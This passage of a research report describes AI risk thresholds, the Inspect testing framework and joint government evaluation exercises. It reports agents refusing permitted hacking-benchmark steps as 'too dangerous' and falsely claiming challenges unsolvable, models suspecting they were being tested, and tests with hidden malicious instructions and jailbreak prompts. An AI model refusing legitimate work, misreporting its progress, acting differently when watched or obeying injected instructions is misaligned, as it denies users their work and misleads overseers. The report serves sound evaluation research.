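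That finding falls below Anthropic's threshold because of how the company defines it. Since version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, the model must be able to substitute for scarce specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world, so helping a capable team a great deal is not enough. The earlier wording referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a change of substance. Still, "significant uplift" to a well-resourced team fits the old wording more easily than the new.

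The same evidence could lead to a different result under Microsoft's definitions. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives a PhD-level expert meaningful uplift in developing and delivering a novel threat, and Critical if the threat is highly dangerous. Mythos 5 would seem to reach at least High if the help it gives extends to novel agents. OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to apply because the model must "enable" an expert to develop such a threat, which could mean making it easier or making it possible for the first time.

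Developers also differ in how much evidence they require before treating a model as over a threshold. In its document for regulators, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes done so because it could not rule out that the model was over. It took this approach in its first announcement about Astra. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, though with more doubt than before. Two companies with the same thresholds and test results could still disagree if one acts on a reasonable suspicion and the other on its best guess.

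System card comparisons are more lopsided in cyber. OpenAI (2026) opens the card for GPT-6 Astra with its Critical rating. When Anthropic wrote the Fable 5 card, Mythos 5 was the strongest model it had evaluated on cyber tasks, but Anthropic had no corresponding level to assign it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 lists the areas assessed under its policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and high-stakes misalignment. A reader who looked only for crossed thresholds would learn that Astra is dangerous in cyber but nothing about Mythos 5, and the missing rating is not evidence that Mythos 5 is safer.

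### Who decides

In each of these frameworks where the decision-maker is clear, the company itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk reports. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Amazon's framework, the team that developed the model applies the safeguards.

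Anthropic has gone furthest in writing down a role for outside reviewers. It must commission an external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the chief executive. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations do this kind of review.

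### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

Google compares its models with other developers' models as part of its ordinary release decisions. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few mitigations are already public. Google can also accept a level of security for model weights because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

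Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow its recommendations if others ignore them. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past its automated research threshold, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
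- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments raise Anthropic's standard when it leads or when its rivals have strong protections. When several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections, Anthropic may delay but has no fixed duty to do so. If it justifies going ahead largely by the risk that others already pose, it must publish an analysis of the competition, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

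Meta's word "uniquely" may have a similar effect. If rival models count among the alternatives, a second model with the same dangerous ability would not uniquely enable anything, so only the first company to develop that ability could cross the threshold. This problem does not arise if Meta compares a model only with non-AI tools.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable for one company at a time, because an attacker who can already use an unprotected model gains little from a second one. But suppose three companies have equally capable models and one drops its safeguards. Each of the other two can then correctly claim that dropping its own would add little risk. Once both do, the first has no reason to restore its safeguards, because attackers could use the other models. All three models end up unprotected even though no company misjudged the marginal risk.

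### The case for a common threshold

A shared threshold would remove much of the excuse for relaxing safeguards, if companies could check that their rivals kept to it. Google acknowledges that some of its mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. Anthropic wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, and urges countries that regulate AI to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

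OpenAI joined this call on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive capability threshold. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to track progress, but they do not specify a first threshold. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

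Downes is right that a limit without a number does not yet constrain anyone. The choice of measure is also a problem. Two companies could agree on a perplexity score far more easily than on the meaning of "meaningful assistance", but a model can get better at predicting text for many reasons unrelated to pathogens. Companies could use a common score to decide when to stop and test, but they would still need thresholds for particular dangers.

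The main argument against fixing common thresholds now is that nobody understands the threats well enough. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. By October 2024 it had concluded that the level of ability it first considered didn't call for them, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. An industry standard based on the 2023 version might have forced every company to spend effort on the wrong problem. Anthropic revised its automated research threshold in both April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. Microsoft similarly defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that the understanding of frontier risks is still changing.

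This objection is persuasive for automated research and for novel weapons, where companies are still changing what they mean to measure. It is much weaker for the threshold concerning people with basic training who want to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already describe nearly the same person and the same danger. They would need to agree on a baseline year, on whether the threshold requires delivering a weapon or only making one, and on how much help counts. The companies could make those choices now and revise them later, as they already do with their own frameworks.

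The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, which METR quotes, call on developers to define thresholds but let each company decide what they are. Until there is a common threshold, developers could at least report their findings in enough detail for others to apply their own thresholds. For example, Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors is more useful to an outside assessor than its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the assessor can compare the statement with any company's definition.

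## Inspect and other shared testing software

Testing whether a model has reached a developer's threshold requires software to pose the tasks, connect the model to its tools, mark the answers and record what happened. Many teams used to write this software from scratch, and differences between their versions could change a model's score. An evaluation framework provides ready-made components for building these tests. The leading example in this field is Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in May 2024.

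### One test, from question to log

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* includes a capture-the-flag test, in which a model must find a secret string of text (the "flag") on a computer.

The test starts from a dataset, a file that lists the challenges. Each entry has an input (the instructions for the model) and a target (the correct flag). A solver then produces an answer. In a simple quiz, the solver sends each question to the model once, but in this test it is an agent that works in a loop: the model reasons about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. It has one tool for running system commands and another for running Python code. Both work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's code away from the tester's own machines. When the model submits an answer, a scorer checks whether it contains the flag. Inspect saves the run in a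 log, where the tester can read what the model did at each step.

The tester also chooses the limits on each run. In the documentation's example, the model has three attempts at each challenge and the run ends after 30 messages. Another tester could run the same challenges in Inspect with unlimited attempts and a limit of millions of tokens. The three attempts aren't independent, because after a wrong answer the model continues the same run with its earlier work available. A reader therefore can't use the formula for independent attempts to predict the score.

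### Who uses Inspect, and what its library holds

JJ Allaire, the founder of Meridian Labs, created Inspect, which UK AISI and Meridian now develop together. In late 2024, UK AISI counted just over 50 contributors, including other testing institutes and frontier developers. UK AISI's later *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on it. Other government bodies also use Inspect, although UK AISI doesn't name them.

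The catalogue in UK AISI's *Evals* lists more than 200 evaluations, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Its 14 cybersecurity entries include Cybench, which takes its challenges from hacking competitions; CVEBench, which tests whether an agent can exploit real web vulnerabilities; and a set of 13 hacking challenges from Google DeepMind's own dangerous capability tests. The catalogue covers biological and chemical weapons much less, mainly through WMDP, whose full version has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

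Many of these tests come from Inspect Evals, which the London non-profit Generality Labs maintains. It holds more than 120 implementations, but on 8 May 2026 it stopped accepting code for new ones. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the maintainers could no longer ensure quality and compatibility within a single package. Contributors now keep a test in their own repository, and Inspect Evals points to a fixed version of it. This makes it easier to re-run exactly the same test later, and an update to one test can't break another. But most of the quality checks inform users without keeping faulty tests out, so a listing doesn't guarantee that anyone has verified the test.

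### Moonshot and the Engineering Playbook

Singapore has its own open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, released in 2024 by the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Moonshot combines benchmarks with tools for red-teaming. A "recipe" pairs a dataset with a way of scoring the model's responses, and a "cookbook" groups several recipes. Users can run both from a web page without writing code. The toolkit is mainly for companies that build applications on language models, so it overlaps only partly with Inspect.

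AISI's Engineering Playbook, from 2026, describes the systems that an institute needs around a framework. It has five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework itself.
- Isolate: containment that matches the risk of each test.
- Connect: a link to model providers that lets the institute audit calls and control costs.
- Run: the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- Scale: supercomputers for hosting the largest models with downloadable weights.

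AISI has published the code for only some of this. A new institute can copy the design, but it still has to get the computers and negotiate access to unreleased models.

### Reading the logs

When a model fails a test, the log often shows whether it lacked the skill, refused the task or ran into a broken tool. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common procedure for analysing these logs. Twelve of its 20 authors work at AISI and one works at CAISI, the US centre, which makes the paper joint research, but the two governments have not agreed to make the procedure a rule.

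Testers following the procedure first decide what they want to learn, collect the logs in a database, and read some by hand. They then narrow the question to something they can detect and build a scanner, an automated detector that may search for keywords or use a language model. Finally, they compare the scanner's output with human labels and use the results.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on Cybench. They ran 40 hacking challenges ten times each, and performance was unexpectedly low. In some of the low-scoring logs, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they had a language model sort the logs into four classes, from no refusal to persistent refusal. In a check on 400 samples, it chose the right class 99% of the time. The check also showed that some models gave up and claimed the challenge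 was unsolvable. The team's definitions had not covered this behaviour, so they added it as an indirect refusal. A scanner can therefore agree almost perfectly with human labels and still miss behaviour that its definitions leave out.

The procedure leaves testers with several choices. Dubois and colleagues don't know how many labelled examples a scanner needs, how much its reliability falls on long logs, or which way of recording an agent's actions works best. Two institutes could follow all seven steps and still report different refusal rates for the same model.

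Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe large hidden errors in a companion paper, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, which also has AISI co-authors. They cite a scoring bug that understated one model's performance by 16% on HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses. Overly strict marking in another benchmark understated a model's performance by 17%. They also found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, which simulates customer service at an airline. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five of its attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. Similar errors in a hacking test could make a dangerous model look safe.

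### How much the software changes a score

METR produced some of the most direct evidence when it switched from Vivaria, a framework it built in 2023, to Inspect. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both frameworks. It reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
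|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's under Vivaria, but 2.1 times as long under Inspect. These estimates are very uncertain, with a confidence interval for Sonnet 4.5 under Inspect of 71 to 437 minutes. When METR compared the scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them. On METR's updated set of tasks, the gap between Vivaria and Inspect almost vanished, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

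Changing the tasks had a larger effect than changing the framework. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed both at once. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and random noise.

The choice of scaffold can affect a model's score more than the choice of testing framework. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's tests on SWE-Bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Changing the company that hosted the model caused the largest swings. Inspect users can choose among several scaffolds, including commercial coding agents, so two users could easily get scores this far apart for the same model.

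Simple question-and-answer tests seem to be less sensitive to the choice of software. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA, the science test, with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. The choice of software therefore matters most for tests of agents, which testers rely on to measure hacking and autonomous behaviour.

### What shared software can and can't fix

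If testers share a framework, one can fix an error in a test and the others get the fix with their next update. They can also read each other's logs without converting them. Epoch AI publishes a log of each of its benchmark runs in Inspect's viewer, so a reader who doubts a score can read the model's answers.

Shared software also makes tests easier to re-run, but it doesn't keep old models available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A library version of a test can also differ slightly from the original. The Inspect version of Cybench, for example, lists 39 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, so testers have to state which version they ran.

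The Network's best-practice guide advises testers to use established software of this kind, but they still have to choose the settings, and a shared default can make results less comparable. When a language model grades the answers in Inspect, the default grader is the model being tested. If a tester compares two models this way, each has a different grader, and Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes favour their own answers. The tester can avoid this by specifying one grader for both.

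Identical code also can't make up for unequal access to a model or determine what a score means. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that staff still have to settle questions of elicitation, comparison groups and threat models.

### Public code and private questions

Tests are hardest to share openly in biology and chemistry, where a good question may contain dangerous information. Inspect keeps the dataset separate from the rest of the test, so an institute can publish the solver, scorer and settings while keeping the questions on its own secure machines.

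Outsiders can then check the scorer but not the questions. Many of the faults in τ-Bench Airline were in the tasks and the answer key, and researchers could find them because the benchmark was public. Similar faults in a secret set of virology questions could go unnoticed for years. Two institutes with separate secret sets are also running different tests, even if their code is identical.

The logs are sensitive too, because if a model answers a hazardous question correctly, the log contains the answer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. This would work for most tests, but redaction could remove the passage an evaluator needs to judge whether the answer was right.

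Institutes could get part of the benefit by running a public proxy such as WMDP first. If two institutes get the same score for the same model, their software and settings probably agree, and a later difference on their private tests is more likely to come from the questions. Multiple-choice questions would not reveal differences in how the two institutes set up agents, so the institutes would also need a public agent test.

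### When everyone has the same bug

When more testers rely on one framework, a single error affects more of them. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for a fault that cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models at an output limit. A fault like this can lower one developer's scores without affecting its rivals'. If five institutes used the affected version, all five could get the same wrong result, which would look like confirmation.

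Shared tests carry the same risk. AgentHarm, a test in the library, measures whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to a model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only after the test was in use.

The usual defence is that open code is easier to check. Anyone can read it, and Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* asks users who find a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it. Some evidence suggests this works. After Kirgis and colleagues finished analysing τ-Bench Airline, they learned that another team had already found many of the same faults. Outsiders can't check a developer's private software this way. But open code helps only if someone checks it, and reading it may not reveal that a prompt suits one model better than another.

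METR found the differences between Vivaria and Inspect because it had two frameworks to compare. Now that METR and Apollo have moved to Inspect, fewer evaluators can make this comparison. Kirgis and colleagues want log formats that work across tools, but they also value the current variety of tools because it keeps the field from settling too early on an inferior design. A common log format would keep most of the benefits of sharing without requiring everyone to run the same program. Testers could then repeat a few important tests in a second framework, particularly when a model's score is close to a threshold.

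## Joint tests by the international network of government institutes

Two government institutes can run the same test on shared software and still get different results. The Network studied this problem in three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In July 2026, it still had only its ten founding members.

In December 2025, the members dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name and changed how they describe its purpose. According to AISI, the Network "re-focused its work" on the science of evaluation, which members present as a way to build trust in AI and support its adoption. The joint exercises had been about methods from the start, so the change in practice was smaller than the change of name. In all three exercises, participants mainly wanted to learn how to test together and treated findings about the models as secondary. The UK is the Network's coordinator for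 2026.

### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on three public benchmarks to find out whether their scores would match. Their experts met weekly and recorded the settings and prompts they chose. They ran the tests on two platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the benchmarks were probably saturated, but the institutes didn't need hard tests to compare their scores.

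The first benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. The US measured an accuracy of 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting the final answer from its text. For example, the software marks a correct solution as wrong if the model reaches the length limit just before it states its answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, reducing its gap with the US from 6.5 points to 0.2.

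The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model invents an answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall, so a model loses marks for adding wrong material and for omitting correct material. For this benchmark, the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score (%) |
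|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's. Neither institute gave worked examples, so the reasoning and the tuned instructions probably account for most of the gap. The US changed both at once, however, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

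The GSM8K gap came from faults in the testing software, and the institutes could remove it by reading each other's logs. Debugging would not remove the SQuAD2.0 gap, because each institute's software did what its staff intended. If a threshold had been set at 80%, only the US would have found the model above it. Institutes can avoid such a disagreement only by agreeing on a prompting strategy in advance or by reporting scores for several. The pilot's participants tried the second approach and also discussed registering their methods before testing.

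Only the US ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the US gave it examples of reasoning in English even when the questions were in other languages, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to test other languages properly.

### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Network presented at the Paris AI summit. The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes two strands, one on safeguards and one on hacking.

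The safeguards strand tested two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists 699 prompts: 251 attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The prompts were translated into the nine languages other than English, although some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran every test on Moonshot and had a third model grade the answers. Staff at the other institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

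Human graders found safeguards slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The safeguards held up best on intellectual property and worst against attempts to trick the model.

The choice of grader could change a score by as much as the choice of language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated grader disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with rates of 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The Japanese rate is surprising because developers have far more Japanese text to train on than Telugu. An institute therefore can't assume that an automated grader will be reliable in a widely used language, and if it uses only automated grading, it may mistake grading errors for a difference in safeguards.

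Some answers were hard for anyone to grade. Models sometimes gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions, for instance in Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite. The human grades had weaknesses too. Most languages had few reviewers, who occasionally changed their minds on a second reading, and the results for each language came from a single run.

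The testers also changed the test of tricks. The original benchmark keeps the developer's instructions separate from the user's message, but the testers merged them into one prompt. Vij and colleagues note that this makes it less clear which instructions the model should prioritize. It also prevents outsiders from directly comparing the scores with results from the original version.

In the hacking strand, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on a private French benchmark. Members agreed beforehand to allow ten attempts at each task and at most 100 messages per attempt. This came to 800 runs on Cybench and 130,000 on the French test. Everyone read the logs in Inspect, and the participants found that agreeing on a setup at the start saved them the work of reconciling results afterwards. Their summary describes how the institutes worked together but gives no scores for either benchmark.

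### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise, the largest so far, tested AI agents. Every member except the US took part, nine in total. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail.

The UK led the cybersecurity strand, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They ran two openly available models, labelled E and F in the report, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written, although the US wasn't participating. After running a common baseline, they varied one setting at a time.

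| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| One of the two main tools removed | Slightly fewer successes, but far more tokens used |
| Additional reasoning instructions | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and F from 56.5% to 55.6% |
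| Step-by-step prompt with one worked example | On Intercode, E fell from 67.5% to 62.8% and F from 56.5% to 50.8% |

In a statistical model that combined all the runs, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on Model E. The report's closing findings attribute this effect to Model F, which contradicts its own analysis. Model F ran with additional limits on unlikely words, which may have reduced the effect of temperature. Two institutes could therefore set the same temperature and still test under different conditions if their limits on unlikely words differ.

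The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Model E solved Intercode tasks in 67.5% of attempts and Cybench tasks in 10.5%. The number of attempts would also have affected the score. Over ten attempts per task, Model F had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, so an institute that allowed one attempt could report a much lower score than one that counted any success in ten.

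The finding on token limits is already out of date. Model E used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but a larger budget hardly helped because the model kept repeating the same steps. AISI's 2026 tests showed that newer models make much better use of additional tokens. Seah and colleagues anticipated this and recommended that testers find the point of diminishing returns again with a comparable model before each evaluation.

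Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

### When a failing agent looks safe

Singapore led the other strand of the July 2025 exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could easily expose private data by mistake. Two other models and human reviewers graded the agents' work.

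The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The automated graders disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient.

These pass rates are hard to interpret because they combine safety with competence. An agent given a harmful task passed only if it refused outright, so one that agreed and then broke down halfway failed, even though it may have done no damage. An agent given an innocent task could fail for purely technical reasons, which happened in about 30% of innocent tasks in English. France's institute concluded that an overall pass rate was extremely difficult to interpret, and proposed also reporting how often an agent completed a harmful task from start to finish. It called this measure "uplift", a third meaning for the word after the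 Frontier Model Forum's and that of Ackerman and colleagues.

On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller agent passed about 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. Canada's analysts found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and suspected that the agent was too weak in the language to carry out the hidden instructions. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. An institute that tested only in Farsi might mistake a lack of skill for effective safeguards.

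### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues also examined how members divided the work. They coded each member institute's role in each exercise, which gave 29 records, with ten for each of the first two exercises and nine, without the US, for the third. They found no later published exercise.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
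|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the marking guide. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over what the exercise tested but not the means to repeat the test. They recommend that every participant receive direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

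The study relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. The pilot's report, for example, names only its three leaders. The reports also can't show whether an institute chose its role. Canada, a rich country with no recorded model runs, may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis.

How the institutes divide the work affects what the exercises can prove about comparability. If one institute runs every test, the results are consistent and members with small budgets can still contribute, but nobody learns whether a second institute would have got the same answer. The pilot tested this with three independent teams and found a 6.5-point error. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the main tests for all ten languages, so an error in its software could have affected every language. The repeat runs by Australia and Japan could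 check only two of the languages.

### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

A later joint study by Singapore and South Korea addressed this problem. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer service tasks in which an agent might leak data even though nobody is attacking it. In one, the agent has to send a meeting summary to everyone who attended without revealing a note about possible legal action to the outside guests.

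Each institute designed six of the 12 tasks. The institutes agreed on the marking criteria, the three agent models and the grading model, but each built its own software to run all the tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
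| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and both institutes rank the models in the same order on each set of tasks. The exception is a 23-point gap for Model B on Singapore's tasks. Almost all of the gap concerns correctness, since both institutes found Model B fully safe in at least 98% of runs on those tasks. The institutes used different tools, limits on run length and ways for the agent to consult a simulated user, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the gap.

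Baek and colleagues also distinguished safe agents from agents that never got far enough to do harm. For example, if an agent never sent an email, the grader marked the check for leaks in that email as "not applicable". On Singapore's tasks, 2.1% of Model A's safety checks were not applicable in Singapore's software, compared with 12.8% in South Korea's. Model A passed 80.0% of the remaining checks in Singapore's software and 87.7% in South Korea's, but fewer checks applied in South Korea's. Without the "not applicable" figures, a reader might take the higher score as evidence of better behaviour.

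### What members agreed on in 2026

Network members met in San Diego in late 2025, and in February 2026 AISI published eight points of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop it, and state this in their report.
- They should explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work.
- They should fit prompts and settings to the aim, which may be to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
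- They should check quality at both the design and results stages, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should make results robust and generalisable, and include estimates of uncertainty.
- They should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

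The exercises support several of these points, but the points are too general to make scores match. In the pilot's SQuAD2.0 test, the US and UK could have followed all eight and still reported scores 9.4 points apart.

Members left five questions open: the flexibility of report templates, the use of risk models, what evaluators should prioritise, how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, and how much to disclose. AISI reports that three institutes had published proposals on the last three questions by the time the Network met in Seoul in July 2026. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to work out first which decision a result would inform and what finding would change it, and to begin with inexpensive tests. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and Canada's about disclosure.

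The question about risk models, which the Frontier Model Forum calls threat models, matters most for dangerous capabilities. Without a risk model, an institute can report that an AI system correctly answers 70% of a set of virology questions, but it has no basis for judging whether that result is worrying.

### The best-practice guide and what it leaves out

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide to automated evaluation at the time of the Seoul meeting. The guide builds on the US draft NIST AI 800-2 and is more specific than the February statement. It requires identical scoring for all models and assigns 70 to 80% of the questions to tuning and 20 to 30% to the final run.

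The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for small tests. Cybench has 40 tasks, so a tester who followed them would report results on only eight to twelve. With eight tasks, one more success raises the score by 12.5 percentage points. Private tests of dangerous skills may well be small too, because experts have to write and check every question. For such tests, an institute might do better to tune its prompts on a separate public set and save all the private questions for the final run.

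Other recommendations address problems the exercises exposed. Evaluators should begin with small trial runs, keep full logs, and record the model version, the company hosting it and whether safeguards were on. If their first scores differ a lot from the developer's, they should find out why before going further. They should also report any sign that the model suspected it was being tested, as happened with both models in Singapore's exercise on agents.

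The guide does not cover uplift studies, attacks on safeguards, the interpretation of results, assessments that need specialist expertise, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the design of new evaluations.

The guide therefore omits most of what an institute would need to make a judgment about biological weapons. An institute could use it to run a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, but would need other guidance to write private questions, compare the model with expert virologists, measure how much the model helps novices in a laboratory, and test whether the model's safeguards hold. It would then have to decide for itself whether the results together showed a dangerous capability. The guide is also only partly helpful in cybersecurity, where the strongest evidence comes from agents. Many of its practices apply to agents, but it doesn't cover tests of them in depth. The Network plans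 to turn to agentic capabilities next.

The joint exercises were similarly limited, as hacking was the only one of the most severe risks they tested. Singapore's February 2025 edition of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary names chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where such evaluations matter, but the exercise did not test them. None of the exercises examined an unreleased frontier model, although the UK and US have tested some together outside the Network.

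Beginning with harmless tests on public models lets every member take part and outsiders read the reports. It also gives members experience that applies to more sensitive tests, because a fault in answer extraction or a misnamed file can spoil a test of weapons knowledge as easily as a mathematics quiz. The Network has probably made its members better at noticing such faults.

That experience may be hardest to apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, where it matters most. Singapore corrected its GSM8K score because three institutes could read one another's code and transcripts. To check a pathogen test in the same way, they would have to share the questions and the model's answers, which may themselves be dangerous. The Network has published no exercise in which its members tried this.

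## Standards bodies and the drafting of test methods

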